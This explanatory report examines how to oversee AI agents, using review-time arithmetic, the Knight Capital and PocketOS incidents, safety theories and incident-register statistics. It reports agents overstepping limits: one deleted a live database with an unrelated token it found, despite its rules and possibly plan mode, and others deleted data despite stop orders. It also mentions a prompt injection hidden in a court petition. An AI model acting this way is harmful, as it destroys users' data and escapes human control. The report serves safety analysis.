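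### Fixed hours and ten times the work

Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a week, such as paying refunds, emailing customers and changing records, and clerks have 50 hours to review them. That gives them 3 minutes per action, which is enough to catch 90% of failures. If the shop then gives the agent more work and it takes 10,000 actions a week, the clerks would need 500 hours to review them all with the same care, but they still have only 50.

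To compare the options, we need to know how the catch probability depends on time. A simple assumption is that each second of review finds the same share of the failures not yet found. If 3 minutes catches 90%, the formula is:

**catch probability = 1 − 0.1^(minutes / 3)**

If the clerks spread their time over 10,000 actions, they have 18 seconds for each, and their chance of catching a failure falls to 21%. They could instead review only the actions that the shop can't reverse. If these make up 5% of the total, the clerks have 6 minutes for each and catch 99% of the failures among them, but they don't see any of the other actions.

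Suppose 2% of reversible actions and 2% of irreversible actions fail. An uncaught failure costs $1,000 if the action is irreversible and $20 if the shop can undo it later.

| | 1,000 actions, all reviewed | 10,000 actions, all reviewed | 10,000 actions, only irreversible ones reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per reviewed action | 3 min | 18 s | 6 min |
| Harm from reversible failures | $38 | $3,018 | $3,800 |
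| Harm from irreversible failures | $100 | $7,943 | $100 |
| **Weekly harm** | **$138** | **$10,961** | **$3,900** |
| **Harm per action** | **$0.14** | **$1.10** | **$0.39** |

When the work grows tenfold and supervisors review every action less thoroughly to keep up, weekly harm grows 79-fold. Reviewing only irreversible actions cuts that harm by almost two-thirds with the same staff, but the average harm per action is still nearly three times what it was before the expansion.

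Selective review remains better in this example unless a reversible failure costs more than about $200. It could cost that much, because an action is reversible only if someone notices the failure in time. If a wrong price stays in the records for six months, the shop can correct the price in seconds but may have to write to hundreds of customers.

Selective review also depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the shop wrongly labels one in five irreversible actions as reversible, weekly harm rises from $3,900 to about $5,800. The formula probably overstates how much clerks catch in very short reviews, since 18 seconds may not be enough time to open the order. It also ignores boredom, which could keep clerks from reaching 99% however long they have.

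### Can tests, rollback and interruption replace approval?

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company thinks what matters is whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when necessary. The experiment with planted commands supports the argument against requiring approvals. If reviewers catch one dangerous command in seven, and fewer as the session goes on, a company loses little by replacing approvals with something better.

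Whether the replacements for review are better depends on the kind of work. Programmers can run a program's tests in minutes, compare the new version with the old one and restore the old one if necessary. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way. If the only way to check a legal opinion is to have another lawyer work through it, no quick test can replace review.

Tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for. When the same agent writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, so the tests miss the error. Rollback requires a copy that the agent can't damage, and it can't undo a sent email. Interruption works only if somebody is watching, so a company that leaves agents running unattended overnight can't rely on it.

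Companies can also prevent harm without relying on anyone's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that keeps an agent's tools away from anything they could damage. The sandbox is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, as it is for most agents. For example, a payment tool can freeze after the third refund to one customer, whether or not anyone is watching.

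People may do much better on the few decisions that remain than the 97% approval rate suggests. When Claude Code presents a whole plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual actions. These rejections show that users read the plans, but not how many bad plans they catch, since many rejections are probably matters of taste. A request to delete a live database deserves similar attention, and a company can help it get that attention by asking for few other approvals. At the software company PocketOS, an agent was able to delete such a database without any confirmation step.

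Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is hard to follow when an important request arrives after fifty trivial ones, so it works best if the trivial ones are approved automatically. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

### Measuring the barrier

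The shop can measure how many mistakes its clerks catch by planting invented bad refunds among the real refunds, with the payment tool set to refuse the planted ones, and counting how many the clerks stop. If they stop 60 of 100, the catch probability for that kind of mistake is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted cases should be as hard to spot as the agent's real failures.

Bainbridge warned against raising a machine's apparent failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting only a few fake refunds a week would avoid this, and the shop could tell its clerks that the tests exist without telling them which refunds are fake. It should repeat the test whenever it changes their workload, because a catch probability measured at 50 refunds a day may not hold at 500.

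## Investigated accidents

A shop can plant fake refunds to measure how often its clerks stop a bad payment, but this test won't show that it lacks a safeguard nobody thought to build. Accident investigators sometimes find missing safeguards because they start from the harm and work back through everything that could have prevented it. In two well-documented accidents almost fourteen years apart, one involving an AI agent and the other ordinary trading software, an automated system did serious damage before anyone could step in.

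### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, the cloud company that stored PocketOS's data, gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

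| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Some time earlier | PocketOS creates an API token, a kind of password for programs, to manage its web domains. The token also permits every other action on the account. |
| 24 April, afternoon | The agent is doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Its login details don't match, and it tries to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a storage disk. |
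| Moments later | The agent finds the token in an unrelated file and sends Railway one command. Nine seconds later the volume is gone, and the production database with it. |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive. |
| 25 April | Rental firms can't find records of the customers at their counters. PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup and starts to rebuild recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. |
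| 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data. |

Accounts of the loss changed within those few days. When Crane wrote his post, he believed that the newer backups were permanently lost, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Techzine likewise reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. But Abdelwahab says that the customer is back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April confirming the recovery. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, also cites Crane for the restoration. Crane's confirmation is stronger evidence than Railway's because he had lost the data and was talking to lawyers.

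The backups had survived. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made them look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Even so, more than two days passed before PocketOS had its data back. Leib's figure of 30 hours of chaos seems to be the time between the deletion and Crane's post.

The agent's instructions are harder to establish. Nobody claims anyone asked it to delete anything. Crane's post describes two sets of written rules, Cursor's own and those PocketOS had added for the project. In a later post, quoted by a commenter on the forum Hacker News, he said the agent "wasn't autonomous" and was in plan mode, in which Cursor's agents are supposed to read files and propose a plan but change nothing until the user approves it.

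Crane's plan-mode claim is plausible because Cursor users had reported similar failures before, although one commenter took it as a sign that he was exaggerating. In the Cursor forum thread *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, a staff member responds to a report that an agent ran destructive commands after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". In another thread, *I can't believe this bug is back again*, staff call unrequested switches out of plan mode a known class of bug. Confirming Crane's claim would require Cursor's logs, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Either a software control failed, as Crane claims, or the agent was restrained only by written rules, which a model can break even after reading them.

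### The missing barriers at PocketOS

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Most commenters on Hacker News blame Crane for leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it and not keeping a recent backup elsewhere. Either company could have prevented the loss.

| Barrier | Who could have added it | Likely effect on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Token stored where the agent can't read it | PocketOS | The agent has no way to send the command |
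| Token that can only manage domains | Railway | Railway refuses the command |
| Separate volumes for staging and production | PocketOS | The agent deletes only test data |
| Confirmation step | Railway | Uncertain, since the agent might confirm by itself |
| 48 hours to undo a deletion | Railway | Crane restores the volume the same afternoon |
| Daily backup with another provider | PocketOS | The deletion goes ahead, but costs at most a day's data |

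Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful, but Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment. He conceded that customers couldn't easily tell which to choose. A token limited to staging might not have prevented the deletion, because the agent's account suggests that staging and production shared the volume. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a staging token could then have deleted it too.

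Crane's first demand was a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to a phone. Several commenters replied that the agent would have answered yes to an "Are you sure?" prompt from the API. They are probably right about a typed confirmation. A code sent to a phone would at least involve a person, although people who answer dozens of approval requests a day tend to approve them.

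The easiest change was the 48-hour delay on deletions. Railway had already built it for its dashboard, the web page where customers manage their storage, but hadn't applied it to commands sent by programs. Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, shows that this gap was known. In it, an employee tells another customer that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. Railway closed the gap within days of the PocketOS incident. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* dates Abdelwahab's post to Tuesday, 28 April, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on 1 May.

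Delaying deletion gives people more time to catch a mistake, and nobody has to predict what an agent will do. Crane was already asking for help within 10 minutes, far less than the 48-hour delay. The drawbacks are small. Railway has to store unwanted data for two more days, and customers who need something erased at once have to wait.

### Why the confession is weak evidence

Crane later asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record", and many news reports led with it.

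A language model writes an answer that fits the conversation so far. This conversation contained the deletion, the rules and an unhappy user's question, and an apology that lists the broken rules fits all three. The agent would probably have written something similar whether it had misjudged the volume, not considered it at all, or left plan mode because of a bug. The apology therefore doesn't help determine which of these happened.

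The confession also has errors and gaps that a reader can find without knowing anything about language models. The one system rule it quotes forbids destructive commands to *git*, a program that tracks versions of code. The agent sent its command to a storage provider, so it confessed to breaking a rule that didn't literally cover what it did. The confession, as Crane quotes it, also doesn't mention the token or the missing delay. A team that relied on it would conclude that the agent should guess less, and would leave the other barriers unchanged.

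Some commenters on Hacker News defended the use of agents' explanations of their own failures, arguing that investigators still interview witnesses even though people also invent reasons for their actions, as Roger Sperry's experiments with split-brain patients suggested. One commenter added that models' explanations match independent analysis more often than chance would predict. An agent questioned in the same session may also still have its earlier notes and tool calls in context. Its explanation is therefore a reasonable source of ideas about the cause.

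Engineers would need an experiment to test those ideas. They could rebuild the staging problem with fake data, run the agent on it 100 times, then change one thing, such as the wording of the rules or the label on the volume, and repeat the runs. If the agent deleted the volume in 20 runs when it was unlabelled and in 2 when it was labelled "production", they would learn far more than by asking the agent.

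### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software lost the company more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) details the causes. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

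The software was a router that split a customer's order, the *parent*, into smaller *child* orders and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers. |
| 2005 | Programmers move the share counter to another part of the software. Nobody retests Power Peg, which can no longer tell when to stop. |
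| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs code for a new stock-exchange programme. The code reuses the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that once switched on Power Peg. A technician misses one of the eight servers. |
| 1 August, 8:01 | An internal system begins to send emails that report the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Seven servers work correctly. The eighth runs Power Peg and keeps sending child orders. |
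| Next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the router is still trading. They remove the new code from the seven working servers, so Power Peg starts on those as well. |

Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. This left Knight with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost about $10 million on these positions for every minute of trading.

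Knight's losses show that a system doesn't have to be intelligent, or even new, to do serious damage. Its router contained no learned model, so it couldn't misread an instruction or search for a password. But like the PocketOS agent, it had permission to take damaging actions faster than anyone could review them, and nothing checked those actions before they took effect.

The SEC says that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the accident. A second technician would have needed only a few minutes to see that one server still had the old code. This check was the easiest change, but it would have prevented only this accident. Knight had made a similarly narrow fix before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider how to prevent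 other systems from sending wrong orders for other reasons.

A spending limit would have protected against many more causes of failure. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but hadn't connected it to the router, so staff had to spot any breach on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The final positions totaled $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in the first second. Had the router stopped there, the loss would have been trivial, whichever server had the wrong code.

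Knight had also installed the new code on a few servers at a time. This precaution usually helps, but it didn't here, probably because the orders that used the flag didn't arrive until 1 August. A gradual rollout can reveal only the faults that the early traffic triggers.

The company paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

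### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book he began after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that accidents often only seem avoidable. By his argument, this could be true even of a $460 million loss that a five-minute check would have prevented. He thought some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because of two properties.

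- **Interactive complexity.** Parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see at the time. Small failures combine into something no one has a procedure for.
- **Tight coupling.** Each step follows quickly from the last, with no slack or pause in which to step in.

Complexity produces unexpected interactions, and coupling spreads their effects through the system before anyone understands them. Perrow called the result a normal accident because the system's structure makes it inevitable sooner or later, not because it happens often.

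Both cases fit Perrow's description quite well. At Knight, three harmless-looking decisions over nine years (leaving old code in place, moving a counter, reusing a flag) became dangerous only when combined with a missed server. The best evidence for Perrow is that skilled staff who were examining the problem then removed the code that worked and made things worse. At PocketOS, a token for web domains, a shared volume and a missing delay combined in a similar way.

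One objection to Perrow's argument is that simple changes would have prevented both losses. He could answer that the changes look simple only because everyone now knows which ones mattered. Before August 2012, checking the eighth server was one of hundreds of possible precautions, and a company that took all of them would have a more complicated system with new ways to fail, as Perrow argued about safety devices in general. Railway's undo feature is a mild example. It worked on the dashboard but not through the API, so a customer who had seen it on the dashboard could easily have expected the API to have it too.

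Perrow's claim is also about systems over their whole lives, not single events. He could accept that a second technician would have prevented Knight's accident on 1 August and still predict some other accident later. A case like Knight's is therefore weak evidence for or against the theory. Perrow thought most accidents had more ordinary causes, such as the failure of one part or bad management. An investigator could reasonably count Knight's among them, because the company had no written procedure for installing code on the router.

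Perrow's idea of coupling is more useful for AI agents than his pessimism. Physics sets much of the pace in a chemical plant, where engineers can't pause a reaction for two days, but people often choose the pace of software. Railway loosened the coupling between a mistaken command and a permanent loss with a change that required mainly disk space. Trading is harder to slow down because a delayed order may be worthless, but Knight could still have capped its total exposure.

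### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged Perrow. In the 1980s they studied organisations that seemed to run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They called these *high-reliability organisations*.

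Researchers found that people in each organization trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. Whoever knew most about a problem took charge of it. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck who saw a danger could halt flight operations without asking an officer first.

Knight did almost the opposite. It sent 97 warnings to staff who didn't normally read such messages, and the SEC found that its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Someone with the authority to disconnect it at 9:35 could have prevented most of the loss without knowing the cause. The case supports the Berkeley group in this respect, because the way Knight's people worked determined how long the accident lasted, even though the firm's structure had made it possible.

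A culture of alertness could not have stopped the PocketOS command once it started, because it took only nine seconds. Good habits had to come earlier. Someone could have checked what the token permitted, or tried restoring a backup and found that the newest usable one was three months old. These habits are worthwhile, but they require people with time for them, and small companies often adopt agents because they don't have such people.

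Critics have also questioned the evidence, because the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and so couldn't tell whether others with the same habits sometimes have disasters. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) on the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion. He found a long series of near misses, including some that safety systems had helped to cause, and concluded that Perrow's theory was the better explanation. Navies and nuclear forces can also spend more on training and spare staff than most software companies could afford.

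### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the 1986 experiment with 27 versions of a program, thinks both camps ask the wrong question. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe as long as something enforces its *safety constraints*, the rules about what must never happen. An accident occurs when the enforcement is inadequate, which can happen even if every part works as its designers intended.

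An investigator using this method writes down the constraint, asks who or what should have enforced it, and looks for the reason it didn't hold. Often the controller, whether a person or a program, had an incorrect model of the situation because some feedback never reached it.

| | PocketOS | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | No single command destroys live data for good | The router never trades more shares than the customer ordered |
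| What should have enforced it | Railway's API | The share counter, or a check on orders leaving the router |
| False picture | The volume belongs only to staging (by the agent's own account) | The parent orders are still incomplete |
| Missing feedback | A sign that the volume held live data | Another part of Knight's system had recorded the orders as complete, but the router didn't receive this |
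| Did a part break? | The token and the API worked as designed | Yes, Power Peg had lost its counter |

PocketOS comes close to Leveson's limiting case. Abdelwahab says that the API treated the agent's request like any other authenticated command. An FMEA that examined each part separately might well have passed the API, which worked exactly as documented. Whether the agent itself failed is debatable, since it had rules against guessing but no part of it stopped working.

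This approach gives a company more it can act on than Perrow's does. The company focuses on the outcomes that must never happen, which are far fewer than the ways an agent might cause them. Railway only had to enforce the rule that deletions are reversible for two days, regardless of why the agent tried to delete a volume. Knight's firm-wide limit would have worked the same way.

After any accident, an investigator can name a constraint that would have prevented it, so finding one is poor evidence that Leveson's theory is right. Leveson addresses this with a method for deriving constraints before anything goes wrong. Engineers list each action that a controller can take and ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long. One obvious entry is deleting a volume, which is dangerous while the volume holds live data. But for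 an agent with a web browser, the list of actions has no clear end, a difficulty that FMEA shares.

The two accidents don't show whether Perrow or Leveson is right. Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect another surprising combination of failures at any company that lets agents act quickly on connected systems. Leveson's approach is better for limiting the damage when that happens, so it is more useful to a company that has to choose its precautions now.

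### Signs of recurrence

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS accident, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted data from a customer's production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable, and Fortune (2025) reports that he promised to separate test databases from live ones, improve recovery and add a planning-only mode. Separating the databases would have protected PocketOS if it or Railway had done so. Crane says his agent was in a similar planning-only mode. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions a more recent case, in which an agent deleted a database on Amazon's cloud along with its snapshots, the stored copies meant for recovery. Madden calls such cases failures of tools rather than agents, which agrees with Leveson but also suits his employer,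 which makes database tools.

### What case reports leave out

These cases show that agents can destroy live data and how it happens, but they provide almost no evidence of how often. Crane reported one deletion. If 1,000 companies gave their agents similar access that month, the rate was at least 1 in 1,000, but if a million did, it could have been as low as 1 in a million. Nobody has published the number of companies, and nobody knows how many other deletions went unreported.

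Reported cases are an unrepresentative sample because they depend on someone choosing to publicize them. The PocketOS case became widely known because the company's founder wrote a dramatic post that included a confession. Other companies may stay quiet because they restored their databases within minutes or because they fear losing customers. Railway's new deletion delay will probably help its customers but make public reports less useful as evidence. If customers now undo their agents' deletions without telling anyone, public reports could fall even though agents delete just as many volumes.

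Case reports also leave out the companies that had no accident. Suppose investigators examine five deletions and find that the agent had access to a powerful token in all five. If 90% of all companies that use coding agents leave such a token within reach, this result would occur 59% of the time even if the token made no difference (0.9⁵ = 0.59). To learn how much the token adds to the risk, the investigators would have to check how often similar companies without an accident also leave one within reach.

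The agent couldn't have deleted the volume without the token, so we can identify the token as a cause without comparing this case with others. For vaguer causes, such as poor training, time pressure or a careless culture, a comparison with cases that didn't end in an accident is essential, because an investigator who looks for these causes after an accident will nearly always find them. Knight left Power Peg on its servers for nine years, and for seven of those the code had no working counter. An inspector who visited at any time before the last week of July 2012 would have found much of what the SEC later criticised, even though the company was trading normally. Incident registers collect more cases than any single investigation can, but those cases are also selected because something failed.

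## Incident counts and how to tell whether risk is rising

To find out whether AI is doing more harm than it used to, researchers and journalists usually turn to registers that collect reports of incidents and count them. The best known is the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It has 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

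A 55% rise in one year is too large to be chance. But most of these incidents aren't malfunctions of agents, and the count would also have risen if people had used AI more or journalists had written about it more.

### How the registers collect cases

Volunteers submit news reports to the AI Incident Database. Editors then decide whether AI played a large enough part in each event, and merge reports that describe the same one. By October 2025, the database held 1,200 incidents drawn from about 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Stanford HAI's report, which uses the database as its main source, says that human editing improves the records but is slow, and that coverage favours English-language media and well-publicised cases. The yearly totals also change as editors add older incidents. TechRound (2026) gives a total of only 346 incidents for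 2025.

How fast the database grows depends partly on what its editors look for. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against using clusters of these incidents to measure frequency. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton, one of the editors, noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched back through the local news. The additions also include older events, such as a wrongful arrest from June 2021. In an earlier roundup, Atherton counted 108 additions between November 2025 and January 2026. The database therefore appears to be growing faster, but the Kosovo search alone accounts for more than a third of the difference.

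The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor instead. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles into events, and language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day. Around ten of these are *incidents*, in which AI led to harm, or *hazards*, in which it plausibly could have. The same page gives an average of 30 a day elsewhere, without explaining the difference. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate case.

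According to Stanford HAI's report, the OECD's monitor counted a record 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. At that pace, it would record about eleven times as many incidents a year as the AI Incident Database. Both count failures in the same world, so the size of a count clearly depends a great deal on the method.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built a register of incidents involving AI agents and other autonomous systems. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation. A second person checked all the labels but could see the first person's choices, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed independently.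 The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

### Malfunctions and misuse in the same total

These totals all include incidents that aren't malfunctions. The OECD counts harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, so a deepfake scam and a harmful agent malfunction each add one incident. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, and it attributes about half of all reported incidents to systems that generate video, images or voices. The share that people caused on purpose has risen every year since 2021, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that malicious use has grown the most, about eightfold since 2022, but cautions that researchers haven't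 fully validated the automatic classification.

The number of malfunctions can rise even as their share of incidents falls. If malfunctions had made up 40% of the database's incidents in 2024 and 30% in 2025, their number would still have grown from 93 to 109. The same caution applies to OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which tracks each of 14 themes as a share of the coverage.

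An incident category for agents can mix malfunctions with misuse and attacks. Atherton puts 11 of the 148 new incidents in a category covering agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least three look like malfunctions, including one in which an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite commands to stop. At least six look like misuse or attacks, such as a court petition in Brazil that contained a hidden instruction for the court's AI system.

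The Agent Incident Registry is easier to separate because Kumar and colleagues record whether there was an attacker, whether anyone came to harm and whether the agent itself acted. Each row of this table adds a condition to the one above it:

| Condition | Records |
|---|---|
| Everything in the registry | 487 |
| No attacker triggered the event | 92 |
| Someone came to real harm | 87 |
| The system itself acted, rather than a person who relied on its output | 77 |
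| The system was generative AI | 34 |

The last step mainly removes vehicles and other physical machines. The remaining count, 7% of the headline figure, is close to the number of harmful malfunctions by agents like the refund agent. Most of the rest of the registry consists of 285 records of weaknesses that researchers found and demonstrated, and only five of these records involve real harm.

This mixture can create false patterns. Among generative systems that acted themselves, 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems involve real harm, compared with 8% for assistants. However, the two groups have different mixes of records. Most of those for assistants are researchers' reports of vulnerabilities, which almost never involve harm, while more than half of those for fully autonomous systems are malfunctions or real attacks. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole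 registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of records, and got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may still increase the risk, but these records aren't enough to tell whether it does.

### Cyera's 188 cases

The security company Cyera published a larger count of malfunctions in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). Halamish and Tokarev began with 7,246 public records, used a language model to clean and group them, and kept 344 after a manual review. They report that in 188 of these, an autonomous system did harm with no attacker involved.

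The number is hard to rely on. The three categories in the article add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total. Financial harm accounts for 19 cases in the text but 10 in the chart. One example, an exposed customer database at Sears, sounds more like a badly configured database than an agent's mistake. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a jump from December. They attribute the jump to companies giving agents more freedom, but more users, or more users who complain in public, would produce the same jump.

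The article is more useful as a guide to first-hand reports. It points to a complaint on the code-hosting site GitHub about a coding agent that deleted much of a Windows drive while running unattended for about 40 minutes. In another complaint, a user said an agent asked to close one cryptocurrency position had moved almost the whole balance, about 1,446 dollar-linked tokens, to a different account. These are users' own accounts and could be wrong, but a researcher can ask the users for logs and the software's maker for a reply. A total in a chart can't be followed up this way.

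### Four reasons a count can rise

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a raw count mixes three things, namely how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how likely someone is to notice and report it. The register's definition of an incident adds a fourth:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harmful failures per unit of exposure × share reported × share that fits the definition**

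If each of the four factors rises by 20%, the incident count roughly doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Only the second factor measures how risky an hour of an agent's work is.

Exposure has grown. McKinsey's survey found that the share of large companies scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. If each company used agents as much as before, this increase would raise the number of incidents by almost half without any change in the agents.

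Incident reporting can increase or decrease over time. Atherton told Booth that the database's count has risen partly because of more media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the opposite effect, in which each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine, and suggests that the resulting under-reporting is the larger problem.

Definitions can change too. In November 2024, the OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to language models for deciding what counts as an incident. It has been relabelling earlier cases with the new method. Until it finishes, the switch may explain part of any difference between counts from before and after that month.

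The most recent months also look safer than they were because many reports arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applies a correction from epidemiology. If the database has usually received 60% of a quarter's incidents by the end of that quarter, 60 incidents at that point suggest a final total of about 100. The paper's model also uses Google searches as a measure of public attention, to discount increases caused by publicity. This adjustment is riskier because people also search more when there is more harm to read about, so the model could remove part of a real increase.

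### Comparing two rates

Suppose a register has good exposure figures and counts only malfunctions. In these invented numbers, agents become much more popular from one year to the next:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 50 | × 2.5 |
| Task-hours | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| **Incidents per million task-hours** | **2.0** | **1.25** | **× 0.63** |

A newspaper could truthfully report that incidents had more than doubled, and the industry could truthfully reply that the rate had fallen by 37.5%. But with so few incidents, the fall could be luck. If incidents are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is:

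**0.625 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/50)) = 0.37 to 1.05**

The change in the true rate could be anywhere from a 63% fall to a 5% rise. The width of this interval depends on the number of incidents, not the number of hours, so 40 million hours of data are less informative than they sound. If some incidents share a cause, the interval should be wider.

The overall rate can also fall while every kind of work gets more dangerous. Suppose the agents do both simple and hard tasks:

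| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 4 incidents in 8 million hours (0.5 per million) | 23 in 37 million (0.62 per million) |
| Hard tasks | 16 incidents in 2 million hours (8 per million) | 27 in 3 million (9 per million) |
| **All tasks** | **20 in 10 million (2.0 per million)** | **50 in 40 million (1.25 per million)** |

Both rates went up, but the overall rate fell because nearly all the new work was simple. The overall rate can also rise while both rates fall, if a company starts giving its agents harder work. A register that records only total hours can't show either effect.

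### What a change in reporting does

These calculations assume that people reported the same share of incidents in both years. If that share changed, the ratio has to be divided by the factor it changed by. Each case in the table starts from the same 20 and 50 recorded incidents.

| Share of incidents reported | Real incidents | Ratio of real rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in both years | 100, then 250 | 0.63 | 0.37–1.05 |
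| 20%, then 40% | 100, then 125 | 0.31 | 0.19–0.52 |
| 40%, then 20% | 50, then 250 | 1.25 | 0.74–2.10 |

If the reporting share doubled, the uncertain improvement becomes a clear one. If it halved, the best estimate is that agents became 25% more dangerous. The intervals account only for chance, so we can't determine which row is right from the 70 recorded incidents without measuring the reporting share.

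A company can do this for its own agents. The refund shop's staff audit 200 randomly chosen decisions a week, whether or not anyone has complained. If they are equally careful every week, they catch the same share of the failures in their sample, and comparing the audit results with the number of complaints shows what share of failures customers report. At a failure rate of 4%, a quarter's audits would find about 104 failures. At 5% they would find 130, a difference that chance could still just explain, so the shop would need about six months of audits to confirm the rise. Audits help much less with rare disasters, because a random sample will almost never contain one.

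The closest figure to an incident rate for companies in general comes from a survey by McKinsey and Stanford's AI Index. Stanford HAI reports that 8% of organisations had AI incidents in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Among the affected organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Stanford HAI treats this as an increase. However, the remaining share, which presumably includes those with more than five incidents, fell from 28% to 21%, so the average number of incidents could have risen or fallen. The survey also depends on managers knowing about their own companies' incidents.

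### Lower risk per task, more harm in total

In the invented register, real incidents increased in every row of the table above, by 25% in the best case and fivefold in the worst. But the best estimate is that incidents per hour of work fell in two of the three rows. When use grows fourfold, the rate has to fall by 75% for the total to stay the same.

Whether the rate or the total matters depends on the decision. To decide whether to give its agent one more type of request, the refund shop needs the risk per request and the clerks' error rate on the same work. An insurer that covers thousands of such shops needs the total, because that determines its payouts. So does a regulator with a fixed number of investigators. People who argue about whether AI is getting safer often misunderstand each other because one side means the rate and the other means the total.

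### When a few failures do most of the harm

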